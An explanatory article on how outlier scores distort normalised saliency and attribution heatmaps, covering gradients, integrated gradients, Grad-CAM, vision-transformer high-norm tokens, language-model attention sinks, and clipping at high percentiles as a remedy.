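# Outliers in normalised saliency and attribution maps, and how clipping helps

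## What is an attribution map, and how do its scores become colours?

An attribution map is an array of scores that measure how much each part of an input influenced a model's output. The parts can be words in a sentence, atoms in a molecule or, most commonly, pixels in an image. Researchers often call a map of pixel scores a saliency map. Developers use attribution maps to debug models, and a doctor can use one to see which marks on a scan led a model to its diagnosis.

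Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take the pixel values of a picture and return one score for each class they can recognise, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". An attribution map explains one class score for one picture by giving each pixel its own score. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, that makes 50,176 scores, too many to read as a table. Software therefore turns them into a heatmap, a coloured picture in which stronger colours stand for larger scores. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that people see the heatmap, not the scores. It gives three reasons a heatmap can be hard to understand: the model reasons differently from a person, the attribution method distorts what the model does, or the display distorts the scores. Changing the rule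 that turns scores into colours can fix the display without changing the model or the attribution method.

### Where the scores come from

The simplest attribution map is the plain gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied to large image classifiers. For each pixel value $x_i$, it records the derivative $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the class score $S_c$ changes as $x_i$ changes. One backward pass through the network computes all these derivatives. The method relies on the network behaving almost like a linear model near a given image. The derivatives are that model's weights, and the size of a weight shows how much its input matters.

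That reasoning fails where the class score has levelled off. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017), a post on The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog by the inventors of integrated gradients, a later method, gives an example. A classifier gave a photograph of a fireboat a score of 0.999961 for the correct label, but when they multiplied each gradient by its pixel value and added up the results, the total was only 0.000046. They then brightened the photograph step by step from black. The score had stopped rising by the time the photograph reached about a fifth of full brightness. At full brightness the slope was almost flat, so the gradients accounted for almost none of the score.

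Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, avoids the flat region by collecting gradients along a whole path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline $x'$, a neutral input such as an all-black image, to the actual input $x$:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

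For example, a model might have a single input, $x$, and output $\min(x, 5)$. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 8, the output rises from 0 to 5, but the gradient at 8 is zero, so the plain gradient gives the input no credit. Along the path from 0 to 8, the gradient is 1 for the first five eighths and 0 afterwards, so its average is 5/8. Multiplying this by the distance of 8 gives 5, exactly the change in output. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. This property is called completeness. Computers replace the integral with a sum, and the method's inventors found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct figure. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of explanations for mammography models, used 64 to 512 steps and aimed for the same 5%.

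Class activation maps (CAMs) start from the other end of the network. The last layers of many image classifiers produce feature maps, small grids that each record where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, added these grids together, each weighted by its importance for one class:

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$$

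Here $f_k$ is the $k$-th feature map and $w_k^c$ its weight for class $c$. Apart from a constant term, the cells of the CAM add up to the class score. The method works only on networks that average each feature map and pass the averages straight to the output. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removed that restriction by computing the weights from gradients. Each feature map's weight is the derivative of the class score with respect to each of its cells, averaged over all the cells. Grad-CAM then sets negative values in the weighted sum to zero, to keep only the evidence in favour of the class and because the maps sometimes highlighted other objects without this step.

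### From scores to a heatmap

An integrated-gradients map for a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 scores, one for each pixel's red, green and blue values. A heatmap shows one number per pixel, so the software first combines the three scores. If a pixel has the scores +0.004, −0.003 and +0.001, Captum, an attribution library from Meta, adds them and gets 0.002. The inventors of integrated gradients, in their post for The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, added the absolute values, which gives 0.008. Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest absolute value, here 0.004. The pixel is four times as strong under the second rule as under the first, and nobody can recover the three original scores from the combined number.

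The next choice is how to handle the sign of each score, which is positive if the pixel raised the class score and negative if it lowered it. Captum can show only positive scores, only negative scores, both, or absolute values, and it uses absolute values by default. This default suits some images better than others. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, reasoned that the sign of a gradient is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard dataset. They found absolute values clearer for everyday photographs, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark background give gradients of opposite sign, although both are evidence for "ball".

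Dropping signs still loses information. In a model that graded diabetic eye disease, Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) found negative scores inside the lesions and positive scores around their edges, which indicated that the network relied on the boundary. A heatmap of absolute values would have hidden this difference. Sundararajan and colleagues (2019) warn more generally that maps from two very different networks can look alike once the signs are gone.

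Coarse maps then need enlarging. A CAM or Grad-CAM map has one score per cell of the feature map, often 14 by 14 cells. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 13 attribution methods on eight networks, used 7 by 7 grids for several networks, so each Grad-CAM score stood for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. Software usually enlarges such a grid by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between cell centres with weighted averages of the neighbouring scores. This loses little, but the resulting smooth blobs can make the map look more precise than its 49 scores allow.

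### Normalisation

The scores are still not ready for display, because their units and ranges are arbitrary. The scores in a gradient map shrink by a factor of 255 if a programmer codes pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1, even though the picture and the prediction stay the same. Integrated gradients have a natural total, but it is divided among many pixels. If the scores of 50,176 pixels add up to 1, the average pixel scores 0.00002, which is black on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Normalisation rescales a map's scores to a fixed range. Programmers use three main formulas for this, in which $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$.

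| Normalisation | Formula | Scores −4, 0, 1 and 2 become |
|---|---|---|
| Max | $s_i / \max_j s_j$ | −2, 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Min-max | $(s_i - \min_j s_j)/(\max_j s_j - \min_j s_j)$ | 0, 0.67, 0.83, 1 |
| Max-absolute | $s_i / \max_j \lvert s_j \rvert$ | −1, 0, 0.25, 0.5 |

Max normalisation suits maps without negative scores, because negative scores fall outside the scale, as −4 does in the example. It keeps scores in proportion, so a score twice as large appears twice as strong. Min-max normalisation always fills the range from 0 to 1, but it moves the zero point. In the example, a pixel with no influence gets 0.67, and the scores 1 and 2 look nearly equal. When the smallest score in a map is zero, as is common in Grad-CAM maps, max and min-max normalisation give the same result. Max-absolute normalisation keeps zero in place and treats both signs alike, so it suits maps that show positive and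 negative scores in different colours.

All three formulas discard the overall size of the scores. Two maps whose scores differ only by a factor of a thousand look identical afterwards, and a reader can tell them apart only if the original minimum and maximum are kept. In the fireboat example, the gradients at each level of brightness were shown as a separate picture, each normalised on its own. According to the paper, the last few pictures would have looked nearly black without normalisation. But normalisation also hid the fact that their gradients were far smaller than those in the early pictures.

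Min-max scaling each map separately is still current practice. In their August 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every map and then min-max scaled it to the range from 0 to 1, citing the "vastly different numerical scales" of scores from different attribution methods. They did this before computing any evaluation score, so it affected their measurements as well as their pictures. Several software libraries also apply min-max scaling by default. *Visualizing Results*, a guide to the display functions of the attribution library Zennit, describes min-max as the standard setting and max-absolute as an option. The display code in Huawei's MindSpore (2021) applies min-max scaling unless the user turns it off, and AiTLAS, a toolbox with its own Grad-CAM code, subtracts each map's minimum and divides by the new maximum.

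Captum, by contrast, clips the highest scores before it scales the rest. Clipping replaces every score beyond a cut-off with the cut-off value. Smilkov and colleagues recommended clipping at the 99th percentile, the value below which 99% of a map's scores lie, because a few outliers can distort the whole colour scale. Outliers are scores far larger or smaller than nearly all others in the map.

### Levels, colours and the photograph underneath

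An ordinary screen image stores brightness in whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the software multiplies the normalised scores by 255 and converts the results to integers. The code of TensorNet, another library with a Grad-CAM display, does this by dropping the fraction. If the largest score in the example map is 0.05, the pixel with a combined score of 0.002 has a normalised score of 0.04, which becomes 10.2 and is stored as 10. Every score below about 0.0002 is stored as 0, just like a score of exactly zero. No later change of colours or contrast can separate two scores stored as the same integer.

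A colour map then assigns a colour to each level. One-sided colour maps run from weak to strong, for instance from white to red. Two-sided colour maps have a neutral colour in the middle, for instance white for zero, with blue for negative scores and red for positive ones. If every level has its own colour, the image file preserves the differences between levels, but a colour map that doesn't match the normalisation can still mislead. Zennit's guide demonstrates this with an artificial map whose scores run from −0.5 to 1. Min-max normalisation puts zero at one third of the range, in the blue half of a blue-white-red colour map, so the attribution looks mostly negative. Max-absolute normalisation puts zero on white. Even with a well-matched colour map, a doubled score may not look twice as strong, because human perception of brightness is not linear, as Sundararajan and colleagues noted in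 2019.

Finally, many programs lay the heatmap over the photograph to show which object lies under the colour. Captum can place it at 50% opacity over a grey version of the picture. MindSpore makes the heatmap more opaque where the score is higher, so low-scoring areas show the photograph almost unchanged. TensorNet adds the colours to the photograph and divides the sum by its largest value. In each case the displayed colour depends on both the score and the picture, so the same score can look different over a bright sky and a dark coat. The fireboat example instead shows the photograph multiplied by the scores, which dims unimportant pixels. With multiplication, however, a black pixel stays black whatever its score. Smilkov and colleagues pointed out the same flaw in methods that multiply gradients by pixel values. If a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background,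 these methods can never highlight the ball.

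## What does one extreme score do to the rest of the map?

In a hypothetical map of 100 pixels, 90 background pixels score 1, nine object pixels score 4, and one outlier scores 100. The object stands out in the raw scores, at four times the background. Max normalisation divides every score by 100, so the background becomes 0.01, the object 0.04 and the outlier 1. Min-max normalisation subtracts 1 and divides by 99, which gives 0, about 0.03 and 1. Either way, 99 of the 100 pixels end up in the bottom 4% of the scale.

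On a black-to-white scale from 0 to 255, max normalisation puts the background at level 3 and the object at level 10. On a standard sRGB screen, level 3 has about 0.1% of the light of pure white and level 10 has about 0.3%, so both look black. If the outlier had scored 4 like the rest of the object, the background would have been at level 64, which is dark grey, and the object at 255, which is pure white.

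Smilkov and colleagues recommended clipping because they found that a gradient map could otherwise come out almost entirely black. The pixel responsible can be hard to spot because it covers only 0.002% of a 224 by 224 pixel map, so a reader may see the darkness and miss the white dot. In a coarse Grad-CAM map, an outlier covers a whole block of pixels and is easy to see.

### Why every gap shrinks by the same factor

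Let $m$ be the smallest score in a map and $M$ the largest, and let $d_i$ be the displayed version of a score $s_i$ after min-max normalisation. The displayed gap between two pixels is then

$$d_i - d_j = \frac{s_i - m}{M - m} - \frac{s_j - m}{M - m} = \frac{s_i - s_j}{M - m}$$

The displayed gap between two pixels is their raw gap divided by the range. If an outlier makes the range 33 times wider, every gap between the other pixels becomes 33 times smaller. In the example, replacing a score of 4 with the outlier of 100 widens the range from 3 to 99, so the gap between background and object falls from 1 to 0.03. Max normalisation divides by $M$, which rises from 4 to 100, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 25, from 0.75 to 0.03.

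Additional outliers don't affect the other pixels unless they widen the range. If one pixel already scores 100 and the range is 99, a second outlier at 60 or 100 leaves the range and the other 98 pixels unchanged.

The same arithmetic applies to any data. RV, Lemaitre and Unterthiner used Californian housing records in *Compare the effect of different scalers on data with outliers*, an example for the machine learning library scikit-learn. In most blocks the average house had between 0 and 6 occupants, but a few blocks had recorded averages above 1,200. Min-max normalisation squeezed all the ordinary blocks between 0 and 0.005. In a heatmap, those blocks would share two of the 256 levels. Max-absolute normalisation had the same problem.

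Some programmers instead subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the values are. This reduces the outlier's effect but doesn't remove it, because the outlier also increases the standard deviation. In the 100-pixel map, the gap between background and object shrinks by a factor of 11 instead of 33. In the housing data, RV and colleagues found that most of the scaled occupancy figures lay between −0.2 and 0.2, while most of the scaled incomes, which had less extreme outliers, lay between −2 and 4.

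A very narrow range has the opposite effect. If 99 pixels score 1.00 and one scores 1.01, min-max normalisation makes the 99 black and the last one white. If all the scores are equal, the formula divides by zero, so programs need a special rule. PyHealth, a library for machine learning with health data, skips the scaling in that case. AiTLAS adds 0.0000001 to the divisor. The evaluation code of *Playing the network backward* (2026), which derives an attribution method from game theory, uses max-absolute normalisation and leaves an all-zero map unchanged.

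### When rounding erases the difference

Compression alone doesn't erase the differences between scores. As long as the scores are stored as decimals, a programmer can multiply them by 99 and add 1 to recover the original map, apart from tiny numerical errors. Differences are lost when software converts the decimals into a limited number of levels. The colour maps in Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, have 256 levels by default.

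Measured in levels, the gap between two pixels is

$$\frac{255\,(s_i - s_j)}{M - m}$$

If the result is greater than 1, the two pixels always get different levels. If it is below 1, whether they get different levels depends on where their values fall. For example, 7.6 and 8.4 both round to 8, but 8.4 and 8.6 round to 8 and 9. For the raw gap of 3 in the example, the result drops below 1 when the range exceeds 765. The following table gives the rounded levels of the background and the object for different scores of the hundredth pixel.

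| Score of the hundredth pixel | Max: background, object | Min-max: background, object |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64, 255 | 0, 255 |
| 20 | 13, 51 | 0, 40 |
| 100 | 3, 10 | 0, 8 |
| 1,000 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 3,000 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The object disappears once the outlier exceeds 2,040 under max normalisation, or 1,531 under min-max. It disappears sooner in programs that drop the fraction instead of rounding, as PyHealth's display code does after min-max scaling. With min-max scaling, dropping the fraction puts the object at level 7 instead of 8 when the outlier is 100, and the object disappears once the outlier exceeds 766.

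Fine detail is lost first because it depends on small differences between scores. Suppose the object pixels scored 4.0, 4.2 and 4.4 instead of all scoring 4. With an outlier of 100, min-max normalisation and rounding put the first two at level 8 and the third at level 9. The map no longer shows the difference between the first two, although the object as a whole still differs from the background.

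The file format can distort the map further. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, studied another kind of saliency map, which predicts where people will look in a picture. They warned that JPEG files store only 8 bits per pixel, enough for 256 levels, and that compression artefacts can have a large effect where scores are low. An error of a few levels matters much more when the outlier leaves object and background seven levels apart than when they are 191 levels apart, as they are under max normalisation without the outlier. Bylinskii and colleagues recommended uncompressed files and noted that storing the logarithm of each value preserves small values better.

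They also pointed out that people who compare maps by eye rely mainly on the strongest locations and barely notice small values. A viewer can therefore miss the object in the 100-pixel map even though the file still stores different values for the object and the background.

### Why a low outlier brightens the map

If the outlier is −100 instead of 100, the scores run from −100 to 4, a range of 104. Min-max normalisation then maps the background to 101/104, or 0.97, the object to 1.00 and the outlier to 0. Background and object are at levels 248 and 255, about as far apart as with the high outlier, but the map is now almost uniformly white, with one black pixel.

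Each displayed score is the pixel's distance from the smallest score, divided by the range. A high outlier extends the range upwards and leaves the ordinary scores close to the minimum, so they look dark. If the outlier is low instead, the ordinary scores end up close to the maximum and look bright. With one pixel at −100 and another at 100, the background would be displayed as 0.505 and the object as 0.52, which are nearly identical mid-greys.

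Low outliers occur in class activation maps (CAMs), whose cells can be negative. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, studied networks that learn only from class labels and then have to locate the object. The usual method is to normalise the CAM, keep the area above a threshold and draw a box around it. The smallest value was negative in most of the maps and exceptionally low in some. In those, the region of very low values appeared black in the heatmap, and min-max normalisation raised the displayed values everywhere else. Almost the whole picture could then pass the threshold, which often spoiled the localisation.

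Max normalisation avoids this problem because its formula does not use the smallest score. With the outlier at −100, it still divides every score by 4, so the background becomes 0.25 and the object becomes 1. The outlier becomes −25, which a display that runs from 0 to 1 normally shows in its darkest colour, the same as a pixel that scored zero. The displayed map therefore does not show how negative the low scores were. Max normalisation also does not protect against high outliers.

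How a method treats negative scores before normalisation also matters. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so −100 becomes 0 and both normalisations give 0.25 for the background and 1 for the object. Taking absolute values turns −100 into 100, and the map goes dark as in the first example. The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues used absolute values, so a large negative score could darken a map but not brighten it.

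### Signed maps

Under max-absolute normalisation, the usual choice for signed maps, an outlier of −100 becomes −1, the background becomes 0.01 and the object becomes 0.04. In a blue-white-red colour map, one pixel is deep blue and the other 99 are almost white. The negative outlier fades the positive scores too, because scores of both signs are divided by the same number. Min-max normalisation would be more misleading here, because it would move zero to 0.96 on the scale and make all the ordinary pixels deep red, as if each were strong evidence for the class.

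Signed maps also have fewer colour levels per unit of score. On a scale from −1 to 1, like the one in Matplotlib's documentation page *Colormap Normalization*, the 256 levels cover twice the range of a scale from 0 to 1. The background and the object, which are 0.03 apart, therefore differ by about four levels instead of about eight.

*GeoXplain* (2026) describes a tool that draws attributions for weather models on a world map. For signed scores, the tool defaults to two-sided colour maps centred at zero. Centring keeps zero at the neutral colour however extreme the outlier is, but it does not restore the contrast between the ordinary scores.

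### What each normalisation preserves

| Property | Max | Min-max |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the scores | Yes, if the largest score is positive | Yes |
| Relative gaps | Yes | Yes |
| Zero stays at zero | Yes | Only if the smallest score is zero |
| Ratios between scores | Yes | Only if the smallest score is zero |

Both formulas keep the pixels in the same order, except that max normalisation reverses the order when every score in a map is negative. It then divides by a negative number, so −4 and −1 become 4 and 1. Otherwise, an outlier that compresses the other scores does not affect tests that use only the ranking of the pixels, unless rounding has first given different pixels the same level. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) uses three such tests, which restore or remove pixels in order of their scores and track the model's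 confidence or accuracy.

A relative gap is one gap divided by another. In the first example, the gap between object and outlier is 96 and the gap between background and object is 3, so the relative gap is 32. Max and min-max normalisation don't change this ratio because they only shift or stretch the whole scale evenly.

Max normalisation preserves the ratios between scores, while min-max normalisation can change them. The object scores four times as much as the background, and max normalisation keeps it at four times with either outlier. Under min-max normalisation, the high outlier leaves the background at zero, so the ratio is undefined, and the low outlier makes the object appear only 1.03 times as strong as the background. A reader who takes twice the brightness to mean twice the influence would be wrong in both min-max cases. A score twice as large appears twice as strong only if the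 normalisation keeps zero fixed and the display shows zero as no colour.

### A single score controls the scale

Under max normalisation, changing the largest score alters all the other pixels in the heatmap, while changing an ordinary score alters only its own pixel. If the high outlier in the example falls from 100 to 50, the displayed scores of the other 99 pixels double, though their raw scores are unchanged. The background goes from 0.01 to 0.02 and the object from 0.04 to 0.08. Under min-max normalisation, changing the smallest score can also alter the rest of the map. As the low outlier rises from −100 to −10 and then to −1, with the other raw scores unchanged, the background falls from 0.97 to 0.79 and then to 0.40.

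Myana and colleagues start from the finding that imperceptible changes to an input can drastically alter its attribution map while the prediction stays the same. If such a change affects the largest score, the whole heatmap can become brighter or darker, even where the underlying scores did not change.

Recent studies limit this influence by clipping. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) clips the range of its heatmaps at the 95th percentile of the scores' magnitude. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical data, caps attributions at the 99.9th percentile before displaying or evaluating them.

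## Where do the extreme scores come from?

In gradient maps, extreme scores start with the ReLU, a common building block of image classifiers that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs behaves like a linear model in a small region around each image, with different weights in each region. When a slight change to the image lifts an internal value above zero, the image moves into a new region and the gradient jumps.

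Smilkov and colleagues showed how large these jumps can be. They gradually added noise to a photograph, keeping it too faint for a person to notice, and tracked one pixel's gradient. The classifier recognised the object throughout, but the pixel's gradient changed sharply relative to the largest gradient in the map. A pixel could therefore have the top score in one photograph and an ordinary score in another that looks identical.

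Depth widens the differences between pixels' gradients, because backpropagation multiplies derivatives layer after layer. If one pixel's gradient grows 1.5 times as much as another's at each of ten layers, it ends up about 58 times as large. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) followed gradients backwards through an image classifier and found that weak background noise grew exponentially on its way to the input. They argue that the noise arises because a ReLU passes every positive value, including those irrelevant to the class.

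### Multiplying by the input

Integrated gradients and several other methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value, or by its distance from a baseline, so variation in pixel values adds to the spread of the scores. With a black baseline, a pixel with ten times the typical gradient and five times the typical brightness scores 50 times the typical amount. Multiplication can also remove an outlier if the largest gradient falls on a nearly black pixel. With a white baseline, dark pixels get the largest multipliers.

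When a map is made by multiplying gradients by the input, some of its structure comes from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a sharp black-and-white edge in the picture can produce an edge in the map even if the gradients have none. But they also note that in a linear model, weight times input is exactly what each input contributes to the output. The extra spread in the scores is then correct for a reader who wants to know each pixel's contribution, but misleading for one who wants to know how sensitive the model is to that pixel.

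### Overlapping peaks in class activation maps

A CAM adds up many feature maps, so it gets extreme scores where many of them peak in the same place. In *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Bae, Noh and Kim (2020) found that the peaks often overlap on a small, distinctive part of the object, such as a monkey's head. The largest value was 0.239 in one map with this overlap, compared with 0.032 in a map whose strong values were spread over the object.

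The weights raise the peaks further. The class score uses only the average of each feature map. A feature map that responds only to a bird's head is active in few cells and has a low average, so training gives it a larger weight. In an example from Bae and colleagues, the feature maps for a bird's head and body both peaked at around 60, but their averages were 2.5 and 9.9. Their weights were 0.04 and 0.01, so each map added about 0.1 to the class score. The CAM multiplies the same weights by the peaks, which gives about 2.4 for the head and 0.6 for the body.

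The head therefore looks four times as strong as the body, although both added the same amount to the class score. The peak is correct, because the head's contribution is concentrated in fewer cells, so each cell contributed more. It misleads only readers who judge a whole part's importance by its brightest colour.

Negative weights can lower the scores of the rest of the object. A feature map that responds to cats' bodies may have a negative weight for the class "dog", but it also responds to dogs' bodies because they look similar. This lowers the CAM's scores for "dog" on the dog's body, so the head stands out even more.

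### High-norm patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. An extra class token collects information about the whole picture. In each layer, attention updates every token with a weighted average of information from the tokens. Many researchers use the weights that the class token gives to the patches to draw a saliency map called an attention map.

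In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found isolated bright spots in the attention maps of most of the vision transformers they examined, often on plain background. The tokens at these spots had norms (vector lengths) about ten times the usual size. In the largest version of DINOv2, an image model from Meta, most norms lay between 0 and 100, but 2.37% of the patch tokens had norms above 150. That is about six of the 256 patches in a 224-by-224-pixel image.

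To find out what these tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers identified a patch's position correctly for 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm ones. In naming the type of aircraft in a picture, they were 79.1% accurate with one high-norm token and 17.1% accurate with one ordinary token. The researchers concluded that the network discards the content of patches that closely resemble their neighbours and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole picture. A bright spot in the sky can therefore mark a token used for storage, even if that patch of sky had little to do with the prediction. When Darcet and colleagues trained networks with a few extra blank tokens, called registers, the high-norm patches disappeared.

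In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high norms in OpenCLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, to fewer than ten neurons in one layer. By changing where those neurons were active, they could move the bright spots to any patch. Moving the spots to a blank token outside the picture cleaned up the attention map without retraining the network.

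*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, March 2026), a reproduction, shows limits to how far these findings generalise. Darcet and colleagues had found high-norm tokens only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, but Baxevanakis and colleagues also found them in small versions of other models. Attention spikes and high norms did not always coincide. *SinkPruner* (2026) shows many pictures in which they do, but in the second-largest DINOv2 model Baxevanakis and colleagues found strong attention spikes where the norms were ordinary. A threshold on norms can therefore miss some of the patches that spoil an attention map. Baxevanakis and colleagues also observed that, as in other heatmaps, the remaining patches had values too low to see clearly.

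### The first token of a text

In a language model, the tokens are words or pieces of words. Each layer has many attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights. A formula called softmax makes each set add up to 1, so the full weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Much of it goes to the first token, which every later token can attend to and which is often just a marker for the start of the text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for such tokens.

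In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Meta's Llama 405B went to the first token for a typical prompt. In a text of 100 tokens, that would leave about 0.2% for each of the others. After max normalisation, their average would be 0.0025, which is less than one level on a scale from 0 to 255.

A large attention weight does not always mean a large effect, because attention multiplies each weight by a value vector, which holds the information to pass on. Barbero and colleagues found that in one head of the language model Gemma 7B, the first token had the smallest value vector, so the head added almost nothing when it attended to that token. They argue that this is useful because it stops deep networks from blending all their tokens together. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) includes this mismatch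 between attention received and information carried in its definition of a sink.

Sinks usually occur together with massive activations, which are extreme values in a few of the numbers that make up a token. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how these activations arise. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 processing blocks creates them, later blocks pass them on, and the 62nd cancels them by adding similar values of opposite sign. Between these blocks, the network's internal normalisation turns the affected token into nearly the same vector for every text, which gives attention heads a fixed target. But by changing that normalisation, Sun and colleagues could suppress the massive activations and keep the sinks, so removing extreme values inside a network does not necessarily remove extreme scores from its attention maps.

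Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace the first token's special role to how attention combines value vectors, which gives that token a different variance from the rest. They produced sinks at other positions by changing which tokens could attend to which, or by raising the variance of a chosen token.

Changing the architecture can reduce sinks. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, describe an experiment by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters. Adding a gate that lets a head output almost nothing reduced attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. Rizwan and colleagues did not see the same effect in their test models, which had only about a million parameters. Kimi K3, a recent model, uses the gate in some of its layers, but its developers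 published benchmark scores and no measurements of sinks.

The first token can also dominate gradient-based attribution. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradient times input to compute how much each input token contributed to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. In the later layers, most of the attribution went to the beginning-of-text marker, so they left it out of all their attribution profiles. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) also excludes that marker, along with tokens that mark the start and end of a message. Excluding these tokens restores the contrast between words, but the displayed scores no longer add up to the full total, so readers need to know how much was left out.

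*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) avoids part of the problem by replacing softmax with min-max normalisation in its attribution method, Grad-ELLM. Softmax exaggerates differences because it raises $e$ to the power of each similarity between tokens. Similarities of 2, 4 and 10 become weights of about 0.0003, 0.0025 and 0.997. Min-max normalisation gives 0, 0.25 and 1, which makes the middle token visible, but these are no longer the weights the model used.

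### Is an outlier an artefact or the real reason?

We can know how an outlier arose without knowing whether the output depends on it. Clipping loses little if the outlier is an artefact, but if the outlier is the main reason for the output, clipping makes that reason look weaker than it was. Smilkov and colleagues did not rule out that scattered bright pixels are central to a network's decision.

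To test whether gradient maps highlight irrelevant pixels, Kim, Seo and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every training picture with random pixels and trained a classifier on the result. Its gradients were still not zero in that corner. This proves that gradient maps can highlight meaningless pixels, but the researchers warn against concluding that every bright pixel elsewhere is meaningless.

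A researcher can test a particular map by changing only its most extreme pixels and comparing the effect on the output with that of changing the same number of random pixels. If the extreme pixels have no more effect than the random ones, their high scores are suspect. But a small effect can also mean that another part of the input supplies the same evidence. If a model's output is $\min(x_1 + x_2, 5)$ and both inputs are 5, setting either input to zero leaves the output at 5, although setting both to zero reduces it to 0. A large effect can also mislead, because replacing pixels in a white wall with black ones may alter the prediction just by making the picture unusual. Trying several replacement colours helps to detect this.

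Transformers can also compensate when researchers mask the tokens with massive activations. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that other suitable tokens then develop massive activations instead. The output may therefore stay the same even though the original tokens had a function.

When Jiang and colleagues switched off the neurons responsible for high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, fell by about 20%. When they instead moved the activity to a blank token outside the picture, accuracy stayed at 71.3%. The network needed the stored information, but not in the background patch where it had appeared, so the bright spot there was an artefact for a reader who wants to know which part of the picture mattered.

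Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) reported a much smaller effect in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers*. Removing the strongest features of high-norm tokens changed the network's representation of a picture by only 0.31%. However, they used the small version of DINOv2 and counted the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms as high-norm. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no real outliers in that version, so the result is weak evidence about models that have them.

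The most precise test of this kind is in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (October 2026), where Zhang, Martin and colleagues studied models that answer questions about pictures. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the object the question was about and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. In four models, they changed only the property that attracted attention to these tokens, not their content. Accuracy shifted by at most three percentage points. The most-attended token never lay on the object before the change, but did in 16% to 72% of pictures afterwards, depending on the model.

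Removing the sinks barely changed the answers because, in the layer where sinks were strongest, they held 29% to 77% of the attention within the picture but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output. In Google's Gemma-4 model family, however, the sinks carried information that the model used, and removing them changed its output. Whether this kind of bright spot is an artefact or a real influence therefore depends on the model.

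Averaging over noisy copies tests whether an outlier is stable. Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to a picture $n$ times, compute a map $M_c$ for each copy and take the average:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\varepsilon_k$ is the noise in copy $k$ and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than 50 copies made little further difference. A pixel that scores 100 in one of 50 copies and 1 in the others averages about 3, while a pixel that scores 100 in every copy stays at 100.

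If averaging the maps removes an outlier, that outlier depended on the exact pixel values. It is therefore a poor guide to how the model treats similar pictures, though it may still be correct for the original. Outliers that remain are stable but not necessarily meaningful, because averaging also preserves artefacts that recur in every copy. Smilkov and colleagues judged the averaged maps by eye on 200 pictures, so their results show that the maps looked more coherent, but not that they were more accurate.

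Comparing attribution methods can reveal an outlier that only one of them produces. If a pixel stands out under gradient times input but not under the plain gradient, the cause is probably its brightness. But two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. For example, where the output has levelled off, the plain gradient is zero while integrated gradients still assigns the input a nonzero score.

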